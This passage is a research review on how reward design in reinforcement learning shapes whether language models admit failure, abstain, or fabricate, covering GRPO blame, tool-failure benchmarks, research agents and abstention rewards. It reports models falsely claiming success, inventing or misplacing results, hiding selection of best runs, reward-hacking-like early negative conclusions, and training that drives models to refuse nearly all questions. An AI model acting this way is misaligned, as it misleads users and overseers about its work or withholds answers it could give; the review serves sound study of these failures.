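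The results on factual questions may overstate what the models learned. Song and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths problems, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any factual question would also score close to 100%. The training data also contained some errors, since the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged only 87% to be correct.

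An unanswerable problem is a close match for the 20-patient trial, although "I don't know" conveys less than an honest report on that trial would, because it leaves out what is missing. Still, the experiment suggests that developers who grade data analysis against an answer key should include some datasets for which the key says "inconclusive". (They could also give abstention a score of its own, between those for right and wrong answers.)

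### How an honest admission receives blame

An outcome reward steadily favours attempting a task over refusing it, because the attempt might succeed. Admitting failure afterwards gives up no such chance, because the attempt has already failed whether or not the model reports it.

When only correct solutions earn reward, GRPO can penalize an honest admission of failure but never reward it. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a puzzle and two succeed, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Before any scaling, GRPO gives every token of the failed responses an advantage of −0.5, including a final sentence such as "I couldn't find a solution." If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the admission gets no signal.

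Staying silent after a failure also gets −0.5, however, so the average effect on the admission's raw score is zero. Suppose that after a failed attempt the model admits it 60% of the time and says nothing 40% of the time. GRPO changes these probabilities by adjusting a raw score for each option. When the model samples the admission, the admission's score changes by −0.5 × 0.4, or −0.2. When it samples silence, the admission's score changes by +0.5 × 0.6, or +0.3. The average change is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.

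In this simple case, the reward doesn't push the admission rate up or down, so the rate drifts depending on which endings the model happens to sample. Training steadily discourages admitting failure only when the model gives up on a search that might still have succeeded, or when updates to other parts of the response also affect the admission.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether this blame matters in practice. In all 517 groups they examined that mixed successes and failures, the blame counted against failure reports. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, they exempted the sentence reporting the failure from blame, and disclosure rose by 19 points on average, with an interval from 2 to 37. Three larger follow-ups, with 15, 20 and 20 pairs, found changes of +5, +5 and −1 points, none distinguishable from zero. Removing the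 blame for failure altogether didn't make disclosure more consistent either, and it lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 6 points.

### The same training, with different habits of reporting

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to report failure, using 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions. Like several recent recipes for training reasoning models, theirs had no drift penalty.

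They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds and tested each resulting model on 20 puzzles that the starting model had failed to solve and admitted failing. The share of attempts that solved the puzzle stayed between 34% and 49%. Failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure, ranged from 26% to 90%. Across the runs, the standard deviation was 18.5 points for disclosure and 4.7 for the solve rate. A developer who checked only the solve rate could not tell how often a model admitted failure.

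When the models didn't disclose a failure, they either said nothing about it or falsely claimed success. In one example, a model said it had verified a result of 10, then submitted an expression equal to 15. Across the 20 runs, false success claims made up 9% to 28% of failures.

Disclosure ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 other puzzles, so the choice of puzzles doesn't explain the spread. The measurement explains some of it, because the main detector matched particular phrases and could miss other ways of admitting failure. With the broadest detector, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points, which is still large.

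Feng and colleagues found wide variation in several other settings:

| Model and task | Runs | Failures disclosed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding the shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, with a prompt asking for failure reports | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
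| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, trained with PPO instead of GRPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

The larger models also varied more in how many puzzles they solved, so the contrast is less clear for them. Small tests of some other models, including Gemma and Phi, didn't show the same wide spread.

Average disclosure in the main experiment fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% afterwards. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below, whereas a steady penalty should have lowered most of them. It seems more likely that the reward didn't depend on whether the model admitted failure, so the disclosure rate drifted.

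Two further experiments show that small rounding differences can change the outcome of training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data the same but varied the size of the pieces into which they split each batch of training examples. The six versions were mathematically equivalent, yet their final disclosure rates ranged from 19% to 85%, while their solve rates stayed between 33% and 46%. Repeating a run with the same split on the same kind of hardware gave exactly the same result every time.

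In the other experiment, they saved a model halfway through training and resumed training from that point ten times, changing only the random sampling of later responses. The final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a meaningless codeword instead of an admission. In the median test, the standard deviation was 10 percentage points.

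The drift also happens with sentences that aren't about failure. Feng and colleagues taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in a random half of its responses. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. They then changed the earlier training so that the phrase always appeared when the prompt contained one marker and never when it contained another. The reward still did not depend on the phrase, but 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end.

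This finding may carry over to null results better than the disclosure rates do. If the answer key for the 400-patient trial is "no difference", a checker rewards that conclusion but ignores the sentence explaining that the trial was large enough to detect a useful difference. That sentence could become as unreliable as the thank-you, and two runs of the same training recipe might produce one assistant that always includes it and another that never does. A clear rule about when to state what the trial could have detected might make this behavior more stable.

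A model that stops admitting failure may still be able to do so. In the 1.5B runs, the failure report usually started a new paragraph. When Feng and colleagues inserted a paragraph break after the last attempt, models admitted failure more often and differed less from each other. Adding a message that the attempt had failed made no consistent further difference, but supplying the first two words of a typical report raised admissions by another 14 points. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that reported nothing had detected its mistake, but a missing report evidently doesn't always mean that the model lacked the information.

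The case for neglect is weaker in larger models and longer runs. The 7B models disclosed an average of only 32% of failures after ordinary training, compared with 80% when a penalty kept them close to their starting point, so ordinary training probably made disclosure less common. Three 1.5B runs that continued to step 600 ended with disclosure rates of 4%, 0% and 0%, although the broadest detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures. Five 7B runs of the same length ranged from 0% to 92%. These runs are too few to show whether neglect alone can eventually eliminate a behaviour or whether longer training actively discourages it.

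### Holding failed answers near the starting model

The repair that Feng and colleagues tested brings back the drift penalty, but only for failed responses in the right format. For each token, let d be ln(starting model's probability / current probability). The penalty is proportional to

exp(d) − d − 1

The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Halving a token's probability gives a penalty of 0.31, and doubling it gives 0.19. In their method, which they call reference anchoring, Feng and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and left successful responses free to change.

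| Setting | Standard deviation of disclosure | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 → 8.9 points | −6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | Reduced by 70% | −8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 28.1 → 9.0 points | +7 points |

Some of the improvement at 1.5B comes from slower learning, because runs that have learned less have also had less chance to diverge. At a similar average solve rate, Feng and colleagues found standard deviations of 8.9 points for anchored runs and 13.9 points for unanchored ones. Anchoring successful responses as well gave a similar reduction but lowered the solve rate by another 2.4 points. The gain at 7B comes from a single model and task, so it isn't good evidence that larger models avoid this loss.

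Reporting can become more consistent without becoming more honest. At 7B, anchoring cut false success claims from 27% to 14% of failures and silent endings from 21% to 2%. At 1.5B, however, false success claims stayed at 18%.

The penalty's effect depends on when and where it is applied. In runs anchored from the beginning, keeping the penalty on for the second half more than halved the variation between continuations but lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. Introducing it halfway through an ordinary run gave no statistically clear reduction in variation. Anchoring only the 16 tokens around the start of the failure report also had no detectable benefit, perhaps because the penalty then covered less than 2% of the text. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as anchoring the whole response, but it lowered the solve rate by about as much. The model has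 to change that same reasoning to solve more puzzles.

Rewarding honest reports directly is simpler where a developer can score them, and it can restore disclosure while the model still admits some failures. In programming tests, however, a reward for accurate failure reports had no effect once the model had stopped writing them, because there were none to reward. Adding an anchor could keep the model writing such reports, but it didn't reliably keep them accurate when the reward depended on the model's own claim that its code had passed.

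## What models report when a tool or an experiment fails

Feng and colleagues trained fairly small models on puzzles that a program could check. Assistants in everyday use look up records, open files and run experiments, and their users often see only the final report. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether that report is honest when one of these steps fails.

### Failures that look like successes

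For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 1,024 requests for exact values that a model could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. They forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable, and retrying gave the same result.

A response counted as honest if it withheld the value and gave the true reason. It counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning, or if it withheld the value but gave a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances" from an assistant that had a tool for doing so.

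The main analysis covers 688 of the requests. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal that mentioned the tool's limits was accurate. An AI judge that didn't know what the tool could do labelled such refusals dishonest, and a human annotator who checked ten of those labels confirmed none of them. Training a model with such a judge would penalise honest answers.

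On the 688 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 14.1% of the time. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error message (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| A response that broke off before the value | 3.5% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
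| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| A placeholder marked "redacted" | 45.3% |

In every row except the first, the tool returned the status "ok". The overall figure is an average over eight equally common types of failure. The dishonesty rate was zero for the two types that produced error messages and 18.8% across the other six, so a benchmark's result would depend on what share of its failures produce error messages.

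Fabrications included garbled tool output reported as fact, as well as invented numbers. For example, a response counted if the tool returned "#Zx!!" and the model wrote that the balance was #Zx!!, although a user would at least notice that problem. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be wrong.

The "no data" row is the closest to a null result. In some of these cases the tool reported that the query ran and found no rows. Sethi and colleagues count it as a fabrication when a model reads missing data as zero or "none". An assistant that made this mistake with the doctor's trial could report from an empty file that "no patients had side effects", a false null result. The 8.1% rate comes from only 86 requests and also covers other kinds of dishonesty.

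### Pressure from the user

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a user's request and a record of a failed tool call, such as a crashed test program or a missing attachment. The failure was visible in every case. Human annotators labelled 3,600 responses. When the models were told only to be accurate and helpful, 22.8% of responses contained a false claim of success.

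Differences in what users asked for may explain most of the apparent conflict with the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found after error messages. Only a fifth of the 100 tasks had neutral wording. The others added urgency, an expected answer, a forced choice or pressure to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), false success claims reached 85% on the forced-choice tasks and were close to zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer ones. These models averaged 28.5% across all five kinds, which implies a rate of up to about 57% on the concealment tasks.

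A user who insists on a choice has ruled out the honest answer, so a model that picks an option may just be following instructions. The annotators still counted an unsupported choice as a false success claim. That label seems right when a doctor might act on the choice, but making an unsupported choice on request is a different fault from hiding a failure without being asked to. Each kind of pressure also had its own set of tasks, which may explain part of the difference in results. Zhu and colleagues don't report having a second annotator check the labels.

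Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made false success claims in 6% of responses, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 34%. By contrast, Sethi and colleagues had found higher rates of fabrication in smaller models and suggested that the base rate depends on capability. The two results may be compatible if capable models are better at detecting failures but also more likely to give an insistent user the requested answer, though neither benchmark tests this.

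### How much an instruction changes

Both groups reduced false reports without any training:

| Benchmark | Instruction | Dishonest responses or false success claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.1% |
| | The same, plus an instruction to check the value | 6.5% |
| | Check the value (replacing the original instruction) | 4.5% |
| | Original instruction, but first write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED | 0.9% |
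| Zhu and colleagues | Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% |
| | Also disclose limits and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% |
| | Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% |

Sethi and colleagues think the OK-or-FAILED line works because it gives the model something to write other than an answer. The other two instructions told the model to check but not what to do if the check failed. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine popular frameworks for building agents, and none specified what a model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, 24.7% of responses were dishonest.

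The extra line helped less in these frameworks than in the researchers' own prompt. It lowered dishonesty from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt (on half of the domains), from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. Almost half of the responses that left the line out contained fabrications, so a missing line is a useful warning sign for developers.

In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, honesty didn't make responses less useful. Annotators judged 74.9% of responses useful with the general instruction and 98.8% with the four fields. They could see the failed tool call and knew what evidence the model lacked, which is more than many raters know when they produce preference data. They could also tell from the fields which responses came from the structured format, which may have influenced their judgments.

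Neither benchmark included a tool that worked, so the results don't show how often these instructions would make a model reject good data. A model that wrote FAILED every time, followed by an honest-sounding explanation, would have scored perfectly on the test by Sethi and colleagues. This matters for null results because an assistant that had become quick to report failure might label the 400-patient trial FAILED. The correct label is OK, since the analysis worked and found no useful difference.

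### Research agents that run their own experiments

A research agent plans experiments, runs them and writes a paper about them, so it often has to notice on its own when something has gone wrong. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark built around 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks, found that coding agents fabricated results or reported invalid ones about 80% of the time. According to awesome-system-papers' *MLR-Bench*, a set of notes on the benchmark, that figure comes from 8 of 10 tasks by one agent, Claude Code. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half to nearly all.

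In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code attempt four machine-learning projects with little human help, and three failed. The models "consistently reported success despite clear failures". In one case, the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless.

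Trehan and Chopra trace part of the problem to how the models evaluated experiments. The models relied on report files written while the experiment was running and didn't look at the raw logs, so an optimistic first report became the evidence for the next one.

The fourth project produced a negative result about a method for detecting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI authors. Two AI reviewers and a human reviewer gave it a borderline accept, and a third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept. One of the AI reviewers listed the lack of a positive alternative as a weakness, and the human thought that exploring other methods would have made the paper more significant. A single paper can't show whether a positive result would have scored higher,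 but one would expect these comments if reviewers valued null results slightly less.

Outright invention may be less common than the figure from MLR-Bench suggests. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' saved files and found 53 reported results without proper support. Six of these appeared nowhere in the files as results. The other 47 were real values in the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate, or one run's result presented as the average of three. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that misplaced values make up 81% of unsupported numbers.

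An agent can hide a null result this way without inventing anything. In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method came from the baseline run, so a reader couldn't tell if the method did no better than the baseline. But the labels record only where each number came from, not whether the mistake made the results look better, so the study doesn't show that agents favour positive findings.

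InnovationEval, another 2026 study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing this. Its agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their records show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that the task didn't allow.

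Raters and AI judges would struggle to catch misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passages and the best-matching entries from the agents' files, and it accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced values. Judges also disagree about whole papers. Of 30 sampled papers, the original AI judge passed 6 for integrity and a second passed 12.

Many readers don't have the files. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 research systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

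### Agents that gave up their positive claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is working with unfamiliar data. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

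The papers were rejected for reasons other than hiding null results. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed. In the first project, the agent gave up its planned main finding after an early null result, then ran a test against a rival method that overturned its next main finding too. In the second, the agent abandoned one hypothesis after another and wrote a paper about the negative result. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agents, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a negative finding. Before the runs, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or repeat analyses until something looked significant.

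But the evidence for the negative results was often weak. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them synthetic or chosen by hand. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that no such signal could work. The agent had presented an ambiguous result as a null one, which is the same mistake as reporting "no difference" from the 20-patient trial. The agent had rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours and had about 110 hours left.

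Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task. Kirgis and colleagues reserve that term for papers that deceive the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported finding. Both views are reasonable, but the disagreement matters for training because if a developer gives credit for any negative finding that sounds honest, an agent can earn it by running weak tests and stopping.

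The task may have encouraged these papers, because the agents had to submit one and couldn't report failure instead. The agents also responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged", to the point that it often obscured what the agent had done. A rater could mark that paper down without unfairly penalising honesty.

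These five runs show that a modern assistant model can give up an attractive claim during days of unsupervised work, but they cover only two questions and can't show how often agents do this. Trehan and Chopra's agents ran on older models, and their evaluations relied on summaries. Either difference could explain why those agents were more optimistic.

### Did preference training cause the false reports?

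Trehan and Chopra believe the optimism they saw probably comes from RLHF, which they say rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. The two tool-failure benchmarks don't compare a model before and after preference training either.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared how often language models and scientists propose null hypotheses, not how often they report null results. They gave 26 models the background and central puzzle from recent scientific papers and asked for hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the papers had predicted no effect in 0.8% of cases, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

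The researchers then compared three base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1% fewer null hypotheses than its base model, the tuned Ministral-3B proposed 91.0% fewer, and the tuned OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no consistent pattern, but two large falls and one tiny rise are still some reason to suspect that tuning reduces null hypotheses. Null hypotheses were so rare, though, that these percentages may depend on a few dozen examples. Instruction tuning also usually includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so even a consistent fall wouldn't show that preference data caused it.

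In another check, closer to reporting, they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same. A model with preference training can evidently preserve a null result that is already in the text when it is instructed to do so.

The tool failures also offer evidence about the cause. A model that had learned to avoid admitting failure should sometimes hide a timeout or a server error, but with the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash hid none of them in 172 cases. It went wrong when it had to notice the failure itself, which looks more like careless reading than reluctance to disappoint. The results under user pressure fit the preference explanation better, because the models made false claims mostly when users pushed them to. But a model could learn to comply with such requests from any training in following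 instructions, whether or not raters disliked honest reports.

The large gains from instructions show that the models could usually report these failures, so a lack of ability explains few of the false reports. Preference training could still be a cause. Raters may have taught the models to give an answer whenever the prompt leaves the choice open, and a clear instruction could override that habit. But the gains would look the same if raters had never penalised failure reports and the models hadn't known that reporting a failure was acceptable.

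Prompts cause some false reports. Telling a model to base its answer on the tool's value raised dishonesty in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10.2% to 14.1% and fabrication in three other models by 6 to 17 points. A developer who sees false reports should check for instructions like this before changing the reward.

### A scientific literature short of null results

Models may also learn from the scientific papers in their training text to expect positive results, before any rater has judged their answers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes how heavily those papers favor positive results. In one comparison, 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, a format in which journals commit to publishing a study whatever it finds. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, so publication bias may not account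 for the whole difference. Another study looked at a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the problem with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share as 92% and uses a replication rate of 36% for the second, which gives a gap of 56 points. Chauhan argues that AI research systems add to the bias when they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge new results, and multiplies factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these steps to get about 2.18. Chauhan chose the factors with related research in mind and did not measure them in a working system, so the total is only an illustration.

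Published papers can also teach a model to write up null results badly. Bao and colleagues cite a study of three psychology journals, which found that authors treated 72% of the non-significant findings in their abstracts as showing that there was no effect. A model that learned from such abstracts might write that the 20-patient trial showed that the doses were equally good. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied drew similar conclusions from weak tests, though nobody has traced that to their training text.

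Publication bias explains the shortage of null hypotheses better than it explains invented bank balances, since looking up an account has little to do with what journals accept. If publication bias is the cause, base models should already be biased. That fits the OLMo result, where tuning made almost no difference, but it doesn't explain the large falls in Qwen and Ministral. Preference training could be adding to a bias that the model had already learned from its pretraining data.

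The bias in the literature may now be growing. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science for statements of no effect or no difference. The share of papers without such a statement had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the change, and researchers may have moved to questions or datasets that produce fewer null results. Future models will train on these papers whatever the cause.

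*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a test that developers could adapt to distinguish optimism a model learned from the literature from optimism it learned from raters. Researchers would give a model the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the outcomes, and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. Developers could run this test on a base model and on two copies tuned identically, except that only one receives preference training. Optimism from the literature should appear in all three models, while optimism from raters should appear only in the copy trained on their preferences.

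## Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

A pass-or-fail check scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong.

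Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks penalise wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did, and state the penalty in each question's instructions. The SAT's penalty made it sensible to leave some questions blank. Other researchers have built similar scoring into training, which has made some models much more reliable but caused others to stop answering at all.

### When answering pays

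Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining earns a. A model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)c from answering. That is more than a when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer costs 3 and abstaining earns 0, the threshold is 0.75. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.2 from answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right expects −0.6. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse. To make t the threshold when abstaining earns 0, they set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

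A small penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make a model report an ambiguous result. Suppose the model's best guess about the 20-patient trial would match the later, larger study 60% of the time. With a penalty of 1, guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The model does better by answering "These data cannot settle it" only when the penalty is above 1.5.

The formula describes the best policy for a model that can estimate its own chance of being right, but training may not find that policy.

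### Three levels of reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a simple version of this reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The threshold for answering is therefore a 0.5 probability of being correct, for every question.

The middle reward level matters when no response in a group is correct. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, the model learns nothing from the group. If abstaining scores 0, it scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. Once a group contains enough correct answers, the average rises above 0 and training discourages abstention. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, abstention became more common in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups that had one.

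The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four question-answering benchmarks, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two levels (1 or −1) | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with two-level training, adding the third level reduced wrong answers by 29 percentage points and correct answers by 8. On CRAG, one of the four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

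The model was worse at recognising its limits on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four. Without documents, it got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong. It would have earned more reward by abstaining on every question.

The size of the middle reward can matter a great deal. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They kept 1 for correct and −1 for wrong, and varied the reward for abstaining:

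| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B abstained | Granite 2B correct | Qwen 4B abstained | Qwen 4B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the jump in Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise. The threshold formula may explain the jump. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have to treat them all as equally likely to be right, so it would switch from answering everything to answering nothing when the threshold passed its overall accuracy. Granite got 47% right before training, and its abstention rate jumped when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen got 68% right, so even the highest threshold in the table was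 below its overall accuracy. Granite could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because about 71% of the answers it still gave at a reward of 0 were correct.

The effect of rewarding abstention also depends on how often the model abstains before training. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended maths problems, and training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left it never abstaining, since there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had got wrong, before training with the same reward. This time it abstained on 81% of the problems and got only 8.6% right.

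### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model nearly always gets a question right or never does. Three methods from 2026 adjust the reward according to how often the model answers each question correctly.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate difficulty from the group of responses that GRPO has already sampled. If p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were correct, they add

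λ(1 − 2p̂)

to the advantage of each abstention, with λ set to 1. If one attempt succeeds and three fail, p̂ is 0.25 and each abstention gains 0.5. If three succeed and one fails, each loses 0.5. They adjust the advantage because changing the reward itself would also change the group's average and weaken the credit for rare correct answers. When they tried that version, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

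The adjustment is zero when p̂ is 0.5, so it strengthens the incentives on either side of TruthRL's threshold without moving the threshold. That may be why the gains were small. TIAR beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that combines how many of the model's abstentions were warranted with how many of the warranted abstentions it made. That is close to chance, and each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR had the best scores in five of six question categories, but the discussion of the results lists it as best in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

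In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a sharper rule. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is correct, and 1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, part of the data uses an ordinary reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for anything else, so that groups without a correct answer don't push the model towards abstaining before it has learned what it can answer. In the second stage, the new rule applies to all the data.

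After training with KARL, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7% of Natural Questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% after training with TruthRL's reward. KARL's share of correct answers was about eight points higher and its share of wrong answers about five points higher, which is a small improvement by TruthRL's own scoring.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and roughly

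1 − p^γ

for abstaining. Here p is an earlier version of the model's success rate on the question, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The method then lowers this reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less often. With γ at 1 and no batch adjustment, answering pays when p is above 0.5. Lowering γ to 0.2 reduces the threshold to about 0.25, which encourages the agent to keep searching.

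For an agent first trained on examples of successful searches, a γ of 0.2 raised the share of its answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed abstention reward did nearly as well as the adaptive one, with 48.8% of all questions correct compared with 50.9% at a similar abstention rate of 22% to 24%.

These methods treat an honest report on the 20-patient trial very differently. The earlier group had two lucky guesses, five wrong ones and one honest report that the data were ambiguous. We assume here that a checker counts that report as an abstention and that the model's past success rate was also two in seven.

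| Reward | Advantage of the honest report |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | −0.58 |
| TruthRL | +0.44 |
| TIAR | +0.87 |
| KARL | −0.58 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2, before the batch adjustment | −0.13 |

KARL treats a lucky guess as evidence that the model knows the answer. That is reasonable for questions like "Who wrote this novel?", where a blind guess would rarely succeed, but a question about which dose works better has only a few possible answers. If seven responses each had an independent 50% chance of matching the reference, the chance that at least one matched would be over 99%, and KARL would then penalise the honest report.

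### How models stop answering altogether

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question. Under TruthRL's reward, answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is better. Training makes abstention more common until every response in a group abstains. The responses then all have the same score, so the reward no longer changes the model.

That would be the right outcome if the model's chance of success were fixed, but training can raise it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38.7% of Natural Questions correctly before training and 56.3% after training that rewarded only correct answers. A model that stops trying at 38.7% never gets the chance to become accurate enough for answering to bring more reward than abstaining. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". They found that the most common groups from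 which a model learns about abstention were those with only wrong answers and abstentions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent without first showing it successful searches, and a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. In principle, answering would have earned more reward on average than abstaining for any question the agent had more than a 5% chance of getting right. The untrained agent was probably below that on many questions, because it hadn't yet learned to search well. With no reward for abstaining, the same training produced an agent that answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

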